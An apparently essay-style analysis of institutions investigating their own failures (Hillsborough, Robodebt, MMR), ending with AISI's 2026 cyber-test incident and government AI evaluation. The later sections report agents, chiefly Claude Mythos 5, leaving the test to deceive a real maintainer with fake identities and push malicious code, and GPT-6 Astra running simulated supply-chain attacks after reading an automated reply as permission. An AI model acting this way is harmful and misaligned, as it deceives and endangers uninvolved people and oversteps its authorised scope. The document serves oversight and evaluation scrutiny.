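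The families bereaved at Hillsborough kept asking for the documents about the disaster. In January 2010 the home secretary appointed a panel, chaired by the Bishop of Liverpool, to oversee their release. The Hillsborough Independent Panel (2012) obtained records from more than 80 organisations, including South Yorkshire Police, and published most of them online. The records showed that the force and its solicitors had marked 194 officers' statements for amendment. In 30 of these, the changes were only to grammar and jargon. The other 164 had more substantial changes, including 116 in which the editors removed or altered comments unfavourable to the force. In 41 of the 116, they removed or softened criticism of the force's leadership or its response.

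The individual edits make the purpose clearer than the totals do. The editors deleted one constable's comment that the control room "seemed to have been hit by some sort of paralysis". Another constable wrote "No one was co-ordinating what we should do". This was changed to say that he could not see anyone co-ordinating, which left open the possibility that someone was. The force had told officers that it was removing opinions and leaving facts. Taylor's team knew about the editing and saw no reason for it, but did not object.

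The panel also undermined the coroner's 3.15 pm time limit. It found that 41 of the 96 people then counted as victims had the potential to survive after that time, the BBC (2012) reported. (A 97th victim died of his injuries in 2021.) New inquests followed, and in 2016 a jury concluded that the victims had been unlawfully killed.

The IOPC, which had access to every statement, found 327 amended accounts, almost one in four of the total and more than the panel had counted. Its analysis also suggests that the editing was less uniform than it had seemed. The editors removed or softened criticism of senior officers or their command in 63 accounts but left it alone in 49. But they removed every reference to officers monitoring the pens or closing the tunnel, the passages most likely to show that the police could have prevented the deaths.

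A second force, West Midlands Police, had gathered the evidence for Taylor and then run the criminal investigation. It didn't answer to South Yorkshire's chief constable, but it interviewed none of his officers and relied on the amended accounts. When its commanders learned of the editing, they didn't check it or stop it. One of the senior detectives had decided by July 1989 that alcohol was a key cause and wrote up the evidence accordingly. He was partial even though he was independent of South Yorkshire Police in most of the ways that matter, and the IOPC found no sign that anyone had told him to write it up that way.

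### Robodebt

Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, and the amount they received depended on it. Robodebt divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and was unemployed for the other six. The system would record her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, even while she was unemployed and entitled to benefits. Unless she could disprove this, which often required payslips from several years earlier, the government told her to repay money she did not owe.

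After many complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry on 10 January 2017. The Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) says the office asked the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, for documents including its legal advice. In February the office also asked the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. That department had held advice since 2014 warning that the proposed averaging was unlawful. It did not hand the advice over, according to Government News' *DSS public servants involved in deception of ombudsman*.

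The Ombudsman's staff still questioned the scheme's legality in their draft report, but the final version omitted those questions, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman at the time, later said he should have referred the matter to a tribunal. The Royal Commission criticised him for not getting outside legal advice and said his report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

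A weak independent report can do more damage than a denial from the department, because people give it more weight. In the robodebt case, people had no way to know that the Ombudsman had not seen the key document. The Australian Government's *Government Response* quotes the Commission's view that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017, when the Ombudsman was starting its investigation. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, but it ran until 2020. It recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

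The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined a scheme that Labor's opponents had introduced, and Labor had promised the inquiry in an election campaign. The new government would clearly have been pleased by a damning report. But the commissioner was a former chief justice of Queensland, the hearings were public, and the findings rest largely on documents that the old government's departments had written. The commission published its report, with 57 recommendations, on the day the governor-general received it.

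The Commission referred several people to Australia's new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which decided in 2024 not to investigate. The NACC's inspector then found that its head, who had a past association with one of those people, had not kept far enough away from the decision. The NACC brought in a retired High Court judge, who reversed the decision. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. The NACC did not refer her for prosecution. The report, as quoted by Canberra Daily, explained that key admissions made during the investigation could not be used in a criminal court.

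In the Windscale, Hillsborough and Robodebt cases, different people were in office by the time the full record came out. A government that publishes embarrassing records about its predecessors is not really judging itself. Elections are therefore a useful check on official accounts, although the Hillsborough families waited through several before the full record was published.

### The MMR scare

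In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and twelve colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. They described twelve children with bowel disease and developmental problems, mostly autism, and reported that the parents of eight linked the onset to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. They wrote that they had not proved a connection, but at a press conference Wakefield recommended giving three separate vaccines until researchers knew more.

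The Department of Health insisted, correctly, that the MMR vaccine was safe. But it had a conflict of interest, because it had bought and promoted the vaccine and paid family doctors for reaching vaccination targets. It had also recently been wrong about the safety of beef. Ministers had spent years assuring the public that meat from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, was safe to eat, and in 1996 they had to announce that it had probably infected people. Parents who remembered this had reason to discount the department's assurance about MMR.

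Newspapers and broadcasters gave the criticism far more credit than it deserved. Many presented one doctor and most of the medical profession as two equal sides. *Towards a Better Map* (2003), by Ian Hargreaves and colleagues at Cardiff University, found that just over half of the people surveyed assumed the evidence was equally strong on both sides because the coverage was balanced. Only 23% knew that most of the evidence supported the vaccine.

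In England, the share of children who had received MMR by their second birthday fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04, below the 95% that health authorities aim for to prevent outbreaks. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008. In 2012 and 2013, an outbreak around Swansea, where a local newspaper had campaigned against the vaccine, produced about 1,200 reported cases and one death.

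Researchers outside the British government produced some of the best evidence against the claim that MMR causes autism. Kreesten Madsen and colleagues followed more than half a million Danish children in a 2002 study and found that autism was no more common among those who had received MMR than among those who had not. Hideo Honda and colleagues studied Yokohama, Japan, where doctors had stopped giving MMR by 1993, and found that autism diagnoses kept rising among children born after that. Diagnoses should have fallen if the vaccine caused many cases of autism.

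The journalist Brian Deer found the problems with the original paper. In 2004 he reported in the *Sunday Times* that Wakefield had received money through a lawyer who was preparing to sue the vaccine's manufacturers, and that he had not told *The Lancet*. Wakefield, like the government he criticised, therefore had a stake in the outcome. Ten of his co-authors soon withdrew the suggestion that MMR might cause autism. In 2010 the General Medical Council found Wakefield guilty of serious professional misconduct, *The Lancet* retracted the paper, and he lost his licence to practise in Britain. Deer later compared the paper with the children's medical records and reported that it had misrepresented all twelve cases. Wakefield denies any fraud.

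Open discussion spread the error and then took about a decade to correct it. A ban on criticising the vaccine in 1998, however tempting, would have taken away the best reason parents had to believe the department, which was that researchers in several countries had been free to look for a link and had not found one.

### What the famous cases leave out

Windscale, Chernobyl, Hillsborough and Robodebt became famous because an official account turned out to be incomplete or false. An internal inquiry that correctly clears a ministry attracts little attention. In a hypothetical where governments clear themselves 1,000 times, 50 of them wrongly, and ten of those errors come to light, an accurate book about the ten could leave readers thinking that self-investigation always fails.

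The same numbers also include forty false clearances that nobody discovered. Histories leave these out too, so the famous cases could make self-investigation look better or worse than it is. To measure how often it fails, someone would have to choose clearances before knowing which were sound and reinvestigate all of them, as the engineers in Gujarat did with the auditors' readings. Reinvestigating disasters this way would be extremely expensive, unlike rechecking chimneys, which is cheap.

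These cases show different ways an investigation can fail. Penney's committee found out what had happened but could not publish its findings. INSAG published a report based on the incomplete account it was given. In the Hillsborough and Robodebt cases, officials changed or hid evidence before an independent investigator saw it. A reform that fixes one of these problems may not fix the others.

### Separating the investigator

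From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. These roles conflicted visibly when its experts estimated in the mid-1960s that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill as many as 45,000 people, and the Commission kept the work unpublished until 1973. Critics argued that it could not judge reactors impartially while also promoting them. In 1974 Congress abolished it, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency. The oil crisis also contributed to this decision, because the government wanted a single agency for research on all kinds of energy.

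The split did not immediately change how the regulators thought. Many of the staff moved to the new commission. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, President Carter's inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator.

In 1974, the same year as the split, Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Department of Transportation. An air crash earlier that year had shown the danger of the department's aviation regulator ignoring the board. After a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario in 1972, the board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The regulator's chief settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of issuing a binding order. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

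Although the board is independent, the regulator can still reject its recommendations. But the board's recommendations and their dates are on public record, so a regulator that ignores them has to explain why after the next crash.

Investigators who are separate from an agency can also lack expertise in its work, and the United States tries to avoid this by placing inspectors general inside federal agencies. They investigate waste, fraud and misconduct, and report to both Congress and the head of the agency. The Inspector General Act of 1978 created the post in twelve agencies. An agency's head generally may not stop an inspector general's investigation. The president may dismiss an inspector general but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons.

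On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. The following month he dismissed the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, a day after the inspector's office warned that the administration's freeze on aid put more than $489 million of food at risk. Trump's defenders say that an elected president must be able to choose the officials who work under him, and Ronald Reagan also replaced the inspectors general when he took office in 1981. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the January dismissals had broken the law. She did not reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued, because the president could give 30 days' notice and dismiss them again. The inspectors' independence therefore depended on whether the president cared how Congress would react.

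### Making officials tell investigators the truth

None of these arrangements would have stopped South Yorkshire Police from editing statements. Taylor was already independent, and he still received the edited versions. The IOPC concluded that the force had been legally entitled to withhold damaging evidence unless someone specifically asked for it, as long as it did not actively mislead anyone. In 2021 a judge stopped the trial of two former officers and the force's solicitor, who were charged over the amendments. He ruled that they could not have perverted the course of public justice because Taylor's inquiry was not a court proceeding.

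The UK's Public Office (Accountability) Bill, or Hillsborough Law, would require public authorities and officials to tell an inquiry if they thought they had relevant information, without waiting for a request, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). They would also have to provide whatever the inquiry asked for, without favouring their own position. Failing to do so could be a crime. The bill would also make it an offence to mislead the public through seriously improper conduct, and would fund lawyers for bereaved families at inquests involving a public authority. The duty could also cover private contractors, such as a company that supplied defective software to a public body, according to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*.

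The IOPC supports the bill and says that a duty of candour might have brought out the facts about Hillsborough much sooner. Robodebt gives some reason for doubt, because officials withheld the legal advice even though the Ombudsman asked for it. The duty would initially cover public inquiries and inquests, though ministers could extend it to other investigations by regulation. Unless they extended it to ombudsmen's investigations, a British official who withheld advice in this way might not breach it. A duty of candour is also hard to enforce against someone who hides a document well, because the investigator first has to learn that the document exists.

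The threat of prosecution could also make some witnesses less forthcoming about honest mistakes. American law takes the opposite approach to plane crashes by barring the use of the safety board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. That suits an investigation meant mainly to prevent the next crash, but it would have done little for the Hillsborough families, who also wanted the police to answer for what they had done.

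The bill stalled for months because ministers and families disagreed over the intelligence services (Markson, 2026, *Duty of candour*). The government eventually agreed to include them, with a secure process for sensitive information. MPs passed the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, and Lawless expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks (2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). The Lords held their first main debate on 1 September, when Alton hoped the bill would end a "depressingly familiar pattern of deflection, cover-ups and concealment" (2026, *The Hillsborough Bill*). On 26 November, UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page still listed it as a bill, with its latest text dated 21 October, so the duty was not yet law.

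## How did the UK's AI Security Institute handle its own testing incident?

AISI, the British government's AI tester, published an account of its own safety failure on 4 August 2026, one week after discovering it. The first official accounts of Windscale, Chernobyl, Hillsborough and Robodebt all took longer. AISI had an easier job, since nobody had died and it had transcripts of what its AI agents had done. It could also have kept quiet more easily, because the people its agents targeted seem not to have known that a government body was involved until AISI told them.

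### What the agents did

An AI agent is a model connected to tools so it can work through many steps by itself. In late July AISI was testing how well agents could break into two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. It tested seven models in 122 runs. It left the agents connected to the internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. AISI did both because it wanted to know the most a model could do.

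According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs went beyond the simulated network between 25 and 28 July and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. One agent, running Claude Mythos 5, took most of them. Anthropic offers this model only to selected partners for cybersecurity work. The agent wrongly concluded that it could finish its task by getting malicious code into a real open-source program. It invented several identities and used them to press the program's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, to accept the code. It also sent messages and files to people unconnected with the test. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

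On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not need to break out of their sandbox, the environment that separates a test from AISI's other systems, and they had not done so.

### Ten runs out of how many?

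AISI gives the number of runs for the two models that strayed, which is enough to work out how often each did so.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

AISI correctly wrote that the overwhelming majority of its 122 runs went as intended, but more than a third of the 122 used models that had no problems in any run. Someone deciding whether to repeat the test with Mythos 5 should expect trouble in about one run in five, which is higher than the overall rate of one in twelve.

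The comparison between the two models is less reliable. The Hacker News warned that 17 actions against 2 is "a count, not a rate", and that AISI had not established that the models ran under matching conditions. The run counts give a rate but don't show whether the conditions matched. If both models were equally prone to stray and every run were independent, a gap as wide as 9 in 43 runs against 1 in 35 would appear by chance about one time in fifty. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The nine Mythos 5 runs that strayed may therefore reflect fewer than nine separate decisions to do so.

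### What AISI said against itself

AISI admitted several mistakes. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had not built live monitoring for the evaluation, so the alert came from general security checks after the agents had acted. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as intended, would not need the instruction.

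These admissions are specific and embarrassing, so they deserve more weight than a denial would. AISI also acknowledged that the faulty prompts were only part of the explanation, since some agents strayed even with correct instructions.

The admission about internet access is probably too mild, though. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, AISI published a post reporting cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, OpenAI disclosed the same day that agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test. AISI could have postponed its runs or had someone watch them, even though cheating in a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger and four days is not long to redesign an experiment.

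### What it said in its own favour

In its post, AISI called itself a capable organisation with strong safety practices and stressed that its own procedures had found the problem. The claim about its procedures is fair, though limited. Its description of itself is hard to reconcile with its admission in the same post that, in several cases, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

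AISI also described its settings as common practice among evaluators. This is well supported for turning off the filters, which Anthropic also calls standard for cyber tests in its account of three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. But Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and a misconfiguration connected them. OpenAI reported a similar mistake in a test involving the security firm Irregular, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. Other evaluators may well have opened the internet on purpose, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not in these cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that AISI's connection was deliberate.

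AISI said that allowing internet access was standard in its cyber testing, but also that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. These statements can both be true if the other tests allowed only limited access. AISI didn't explain in its post why the test involved in the incident lacked those controls.

AISI said that its investigations had "not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". It acknowledged that some actions had a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances, such as when a member of the public opened the malicious code inside an isolated environment. AISI apparently did not count the hours that strangers spent fending off the attack as harm.

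### The student and the minister

The member of the public was probably Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on a Reuters interview, describes how he noticed the malicious code and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent altered the code, argued with him and used a second false account to vouch for the first. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, analysed it with the help of another copy of Claude, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change.

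Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, gave a shorter account in a statement to The Indian Express: "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly." AISI did act quickly once its alarm went off. But the agents' activity had begun three days earlier, and Demir had identified the attack while the agent was still running, presumably before anyone at AISI knew about it. AISI stopped its own agent, but Demir and the maintainer kept the code out of the program.

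Narayan's better argument was that the government set AISI up to find and share new behaviour of this kind. Anthropic also praised AISI, thanking it for its "leadership on this incident" in a statement that Mint quotes. That praise is weak evidence, because it was Anthropic's model that had misbehaved and AISI tests the company's models.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, was less impressed. "It happened again," he wrote, and this time a government institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". That puts AISI in the same position as the developers it evaluates, which seems right for this purpose, because a stranger who receives a malicious file has the same complaint whether the sender was testing a model for profit or for the public.

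Some of the criticism came from inside the government. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said after this and similar incidents that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". He did not name AISI, but AISI had discovered its own incident that way. Although both bodies belong to the same government, the NCSC probably risked little by saying so.

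### From the pause to the October analyses

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and began looking for similar behaviour it had missed. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews.

On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume. AISI had promised tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs evaluations. It said it had now made all three changes, with support from the NCSC, as the first phase of longer work. That support presumably improved the safeguards, but it also made the NCSC a weaker judge of them, because any failure would partly reflect on its own advice.

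Three weeks later, on 23 October, AISI (2026) published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, like those agents use to continue long tasks, and then either let it carry on or asked whether the next step would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often agreed that an attack would do harm and then went ahead. Its mistakes about whether a target was real always allowed it to continue, which AISI called motivated reasoning.

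Anthropic published a separate analysis on the same day. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* calls the two analyses a joint review, but AISI says that Anthropic worked independently. Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the transcript, and it began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. The 83% can't be compared with the 21% in the table, because the replays started from a point that most runs may never have reached.

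Anthropic's result is the best outside support for AISI's account. AISI has an interest in blaming the model and Anthropic has an interest in blaming the test, yet Anthropic found that its own model was much more inclined to attack than the others. The model's inclinations explain why it chose to attack, but they don't excuse the test, whose open connection let the attack reach a real person. AISI accepts this, and wrote in October that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

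AISI's September work also weakens one defence of the original design. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks of the same general kind. So a tester can discover this tendency without exposing any real maintainer to it. But AISI may have known what to simulate only because of the July incident.

### Has anyone else examined it?

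In August AISI said it intended to work with METR, the American nonprofit, on an independent review, and that the two were still settling its scope. On 17 November, fifteen weeks later, AISI's blog listed no such review, and neither a review nor an agreed scope seems to have been published elsewhere. AISI had therefore announced the resumption of most of its work without a published outside opinion on whether its changes were adequate.

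Anthropic was more forthcoming than AISI about how its incidents would be investigated. METR, whose investigation covers Anthropic's incidents but not AISI's, was to have eight weeks, with the option of more, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. If AISI published similar terms, readers could judge whether its review was thorough.

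METR has already said that such an investigation should establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether agents worked together, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It also wants investigators to trace the behaviour to its causes in training, which may mean running the model and examining its training data. AISI could provide evidence on the first three points by itself, but the training data belong to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder also notes that METR works with AISI. METR should say what that relationship involves, though the relationship is no reason to reject its review.

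No parliamentary committee or public auditor appears to have published an examination of the incident. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee in September, but the passages quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* are about which new models AISI could test. In November, a Commons committee published a long report on AI safety. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* says the report recommended a regulator separate from AISI, with power to pause high-risk training and testing. The article's summary of the report does not mention the July incident, and it isn't clear whether the regulator could pause a test that AISI was running.

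In October Narayan promised amendments to a cybersecurity bill to ensure that serious AI incidents "can be properly reviewed", Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports. Many details were still undecided. The important one here is whether someone outside AISI's department would review AISI's own incidents.

### AISI as its own judge

AISI was better placed than anyone else to find out what had happened. It had the transcripts, the network logs and the staff who designed the test, and few organisations are better at interpreting such material. It lacked only the developers' knowledge of how they had trained the models.

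AISI also had a good deal to lose, because its value to the government depends on its reputation. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offers AISI's services to AI companies as an independent evaluator and its expertise to other countries. A finding that AISI had been reckless would have embarrassed him as well as its managers, while a finding that the models had done something new and alarming would have strengthened the case for having an AISI. Its account of its own mistakes is therefore better evidence of candour than its account of deception by AI.

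AISI chose what to disclose, which remedies to adopt and when it was safe to resume. It used these powers fairly well. Before publishing, it warned GitHub, which hosted the program, and the GitHub users the agent had contacted. But nobody outside the government seems to have been able to make it do any of this. Out-Law News quotes AISI as saying that the incident "warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action", but so far AISI has supplied most of the scrutiny itself.

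| AISI's statement | What an outsider has to go on |
|---|---|
| An agent tried to get malicious code into a real program | Demir's account, the maintainer's public response and GitHub's records |
| Mythos 5 readily began the attack | Anthropic's replays |
| Agents strayed in 10 of 122 runs | AISI's word |
| Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert | AISI's word |
| No agent tried to break out of the sandbox | AISI's word |
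| There is no evidence of real-world harm | AISI's word, though anyone harmed can now come forward |
| The three security changes are in place | AISI's word and the involvement of the NCSC |

The attack on the open-source program is easy to confirm because it happened in public and other people saw it. Some of the evidence may no longer be public, since AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. Leaving malicious code online would have been worse, but the removal makes copies held by GitHub and the people involved more important.

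Most of the statements that rest on AISI's word are about how well it behaved. Nothing suggests that they are false, and AISI would be unlikely to have published the run counts if it were trying to hide its failures. But an outsider can't tell from a summary whether the searchers missed an eleventh run, or whether the new monitoring would have caught the July agent in its first hour. Publishing all the transcripts would expose attack methods and strangers' personal details, but METR could read them in confidence, recheck a random sample of the runs that AISI classed as harmless, and replay the July attack against the new controls.

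## Can a government fairly evaluate AI developers' safety claims?

AISI had a reputation to protect when it investigated its own incident. It has much less at stake when it tests a new OpenAI model, because OpenAI can't cut its budget or dismiss its staff. A government therefore seems well suited to judging a developer's safety claims, although in Britain and America the developer decides which unreleased models the government may test. The same government may also be buying the company's products, helping it to export them or fighting it in court.

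### How a government test works

Neither British nor American law requires developers to submit models for testing before release. Access depends on voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic have had with the American centre, CAISI, since 2024. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI signed too, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article describes these five as every major American developer, though that omits Meta. Companies that have signed can still withhold models, and ITPro has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new ones from AISI.

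Developers often reduce or remove a model's safeguards before they hand it over, but AISI also tests the safeguards themselves. Its experts needed minutes to find a general way round the safeguards of one generation of models and several hours for a later one, about forty times as long, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from DSIT, the British science department that contains AISI. Every system they tested remained vulnerable in some way.

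Launch dates leave little time for testing. The AI Security Institute explained in 2024 that it began with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. If these showed a jump in a dangerous ability, staff would spend another week or two adapting the tests to the model by hand. If a result was very worrying, the institute would bring in specialists for several weeks. This approach saves effort, but the institute acknowledged that if the quick tests miss a danger, nobody runs the slow ones.

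State testers can also use secret information, such as which methods a hostile state's hackers are using this year. A realistic test may depend on that information, and a private laboratory can't easily get it, even though it can hire experts. But outsiders can't check a test whose questions are secret.

The developer usually hears the result first so that it can fix any faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and in about half of its attempts it could take over the computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI's account is good evidence of CAISI's skill, since OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate the flaws in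 its own product. It is weaker evidence that developers fix what CAISI finds, because companies are unlikely to publicize flaws they haven't fixed.

Ministers may learn of a study's findings next, and the public learns of them last, if at all. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that AISI published a study of two OpenAI models on 1 December 2026, and that Prime Minister Burnham had already seen the findings when he called for a clear line on human control of AI the day before.

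### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 AISI published a finding that an outsider could hardly have made. That summer, agents in several cyber tests had attacked real targets unrelated to the tests. AISI wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same, and OpenAI gave AISI the model before release, with its cyberattack filters switched off. Other language models simulated everything the agent encountered, so none of its actions reached a real person (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

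A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people will install. Astra completed one in 29.2% of the runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It invented identities to deceive developers and used false accounts to argue against correct security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that the model often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

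The public version of Astra has filters designed to block such attacks, so 29.2% is not the rate to expect from the product. But a tester who had only the product would have learned mostly about the filters. The study's main weakness is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model might attack more freely if it thought nobody could get hurt, or behave better if it thought someone was testing it. AISI concluded only that Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

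OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* is more reassuring. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. OpenAI's and AISI's findings may both be right, since they tested Astra in different settings. Still, someone who had read only the overview would probably have expected Astra to behave more safely than Sol in AISI's test too.

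AISI also publishes results that are favourable to developers. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether models, including an unreleased one from Anthropic, would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). An institute that only wanted to alarm people would have had little reason to publish that result.

AISI had a better opportunity to exaggerate in its December study. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in, and expected it to withstand models for much longer. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models took control of the network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost at $168 a run for GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model. AISI nonetheless gave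 many reasons to interpret the result cautiously. The network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off an important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than intended. Admitting the router mistake is embarrassing for a body that designs tests, and it weakens a result that suited the prime minister's message.

### Three evaluators compared

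The European Union can compel developers to cooperate, whereas Britain and America rely on their goodwill. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the duties that the AI Act of 2024 places on makers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

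| | AISI (UK) | CAISI, now CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand access, order changes or withdrawal, and fine |
| Money | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 125 in 2025, for all its tasks |
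| Publication | Frequent reports on named models | Reportedly told to stop in June 2026 | Receives developers' safety reports in confidence |
| Line of command | Science department and its ministers | Commerce Department and, according to unnamed former officials, informally a White House office | European Commission |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the staff comparison and the details of CAISI's loan. It also notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some that the companies left out, but outsiders can't tell.

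AISI's influence comes partly from being close to the government. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer. That helps AISI's warnings reach someone who can act on them, but it also gives ministers an easy way to let AISI know which warnings they would like.

The European office has the strongest powers, but it too has conflicting duties. It must also encourage Europeans to develop and use AI, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors. It has less reason to protect the largest American developers, since few of their profits go to Europe, but it might have more reason to go easy on a European developer such as Mistral.

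### CAISI loses its director and its reports

In April 2026, CAISI gained a new director, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the post, but he was out of the job four days later. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

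The concern had some basis, since a former employee might go easy on old colleagues, and people outside the companies might suspect him of it even if he didn't. But under the test in Ebner, the critic has to show how an interest would bias the judge's decision, and Burns no longer held shares whose value a good result would raise. If friendship was the worry, he could have left Anthropic's models to a deputy. His removal also showed his successor that the White House could end the job within a week.

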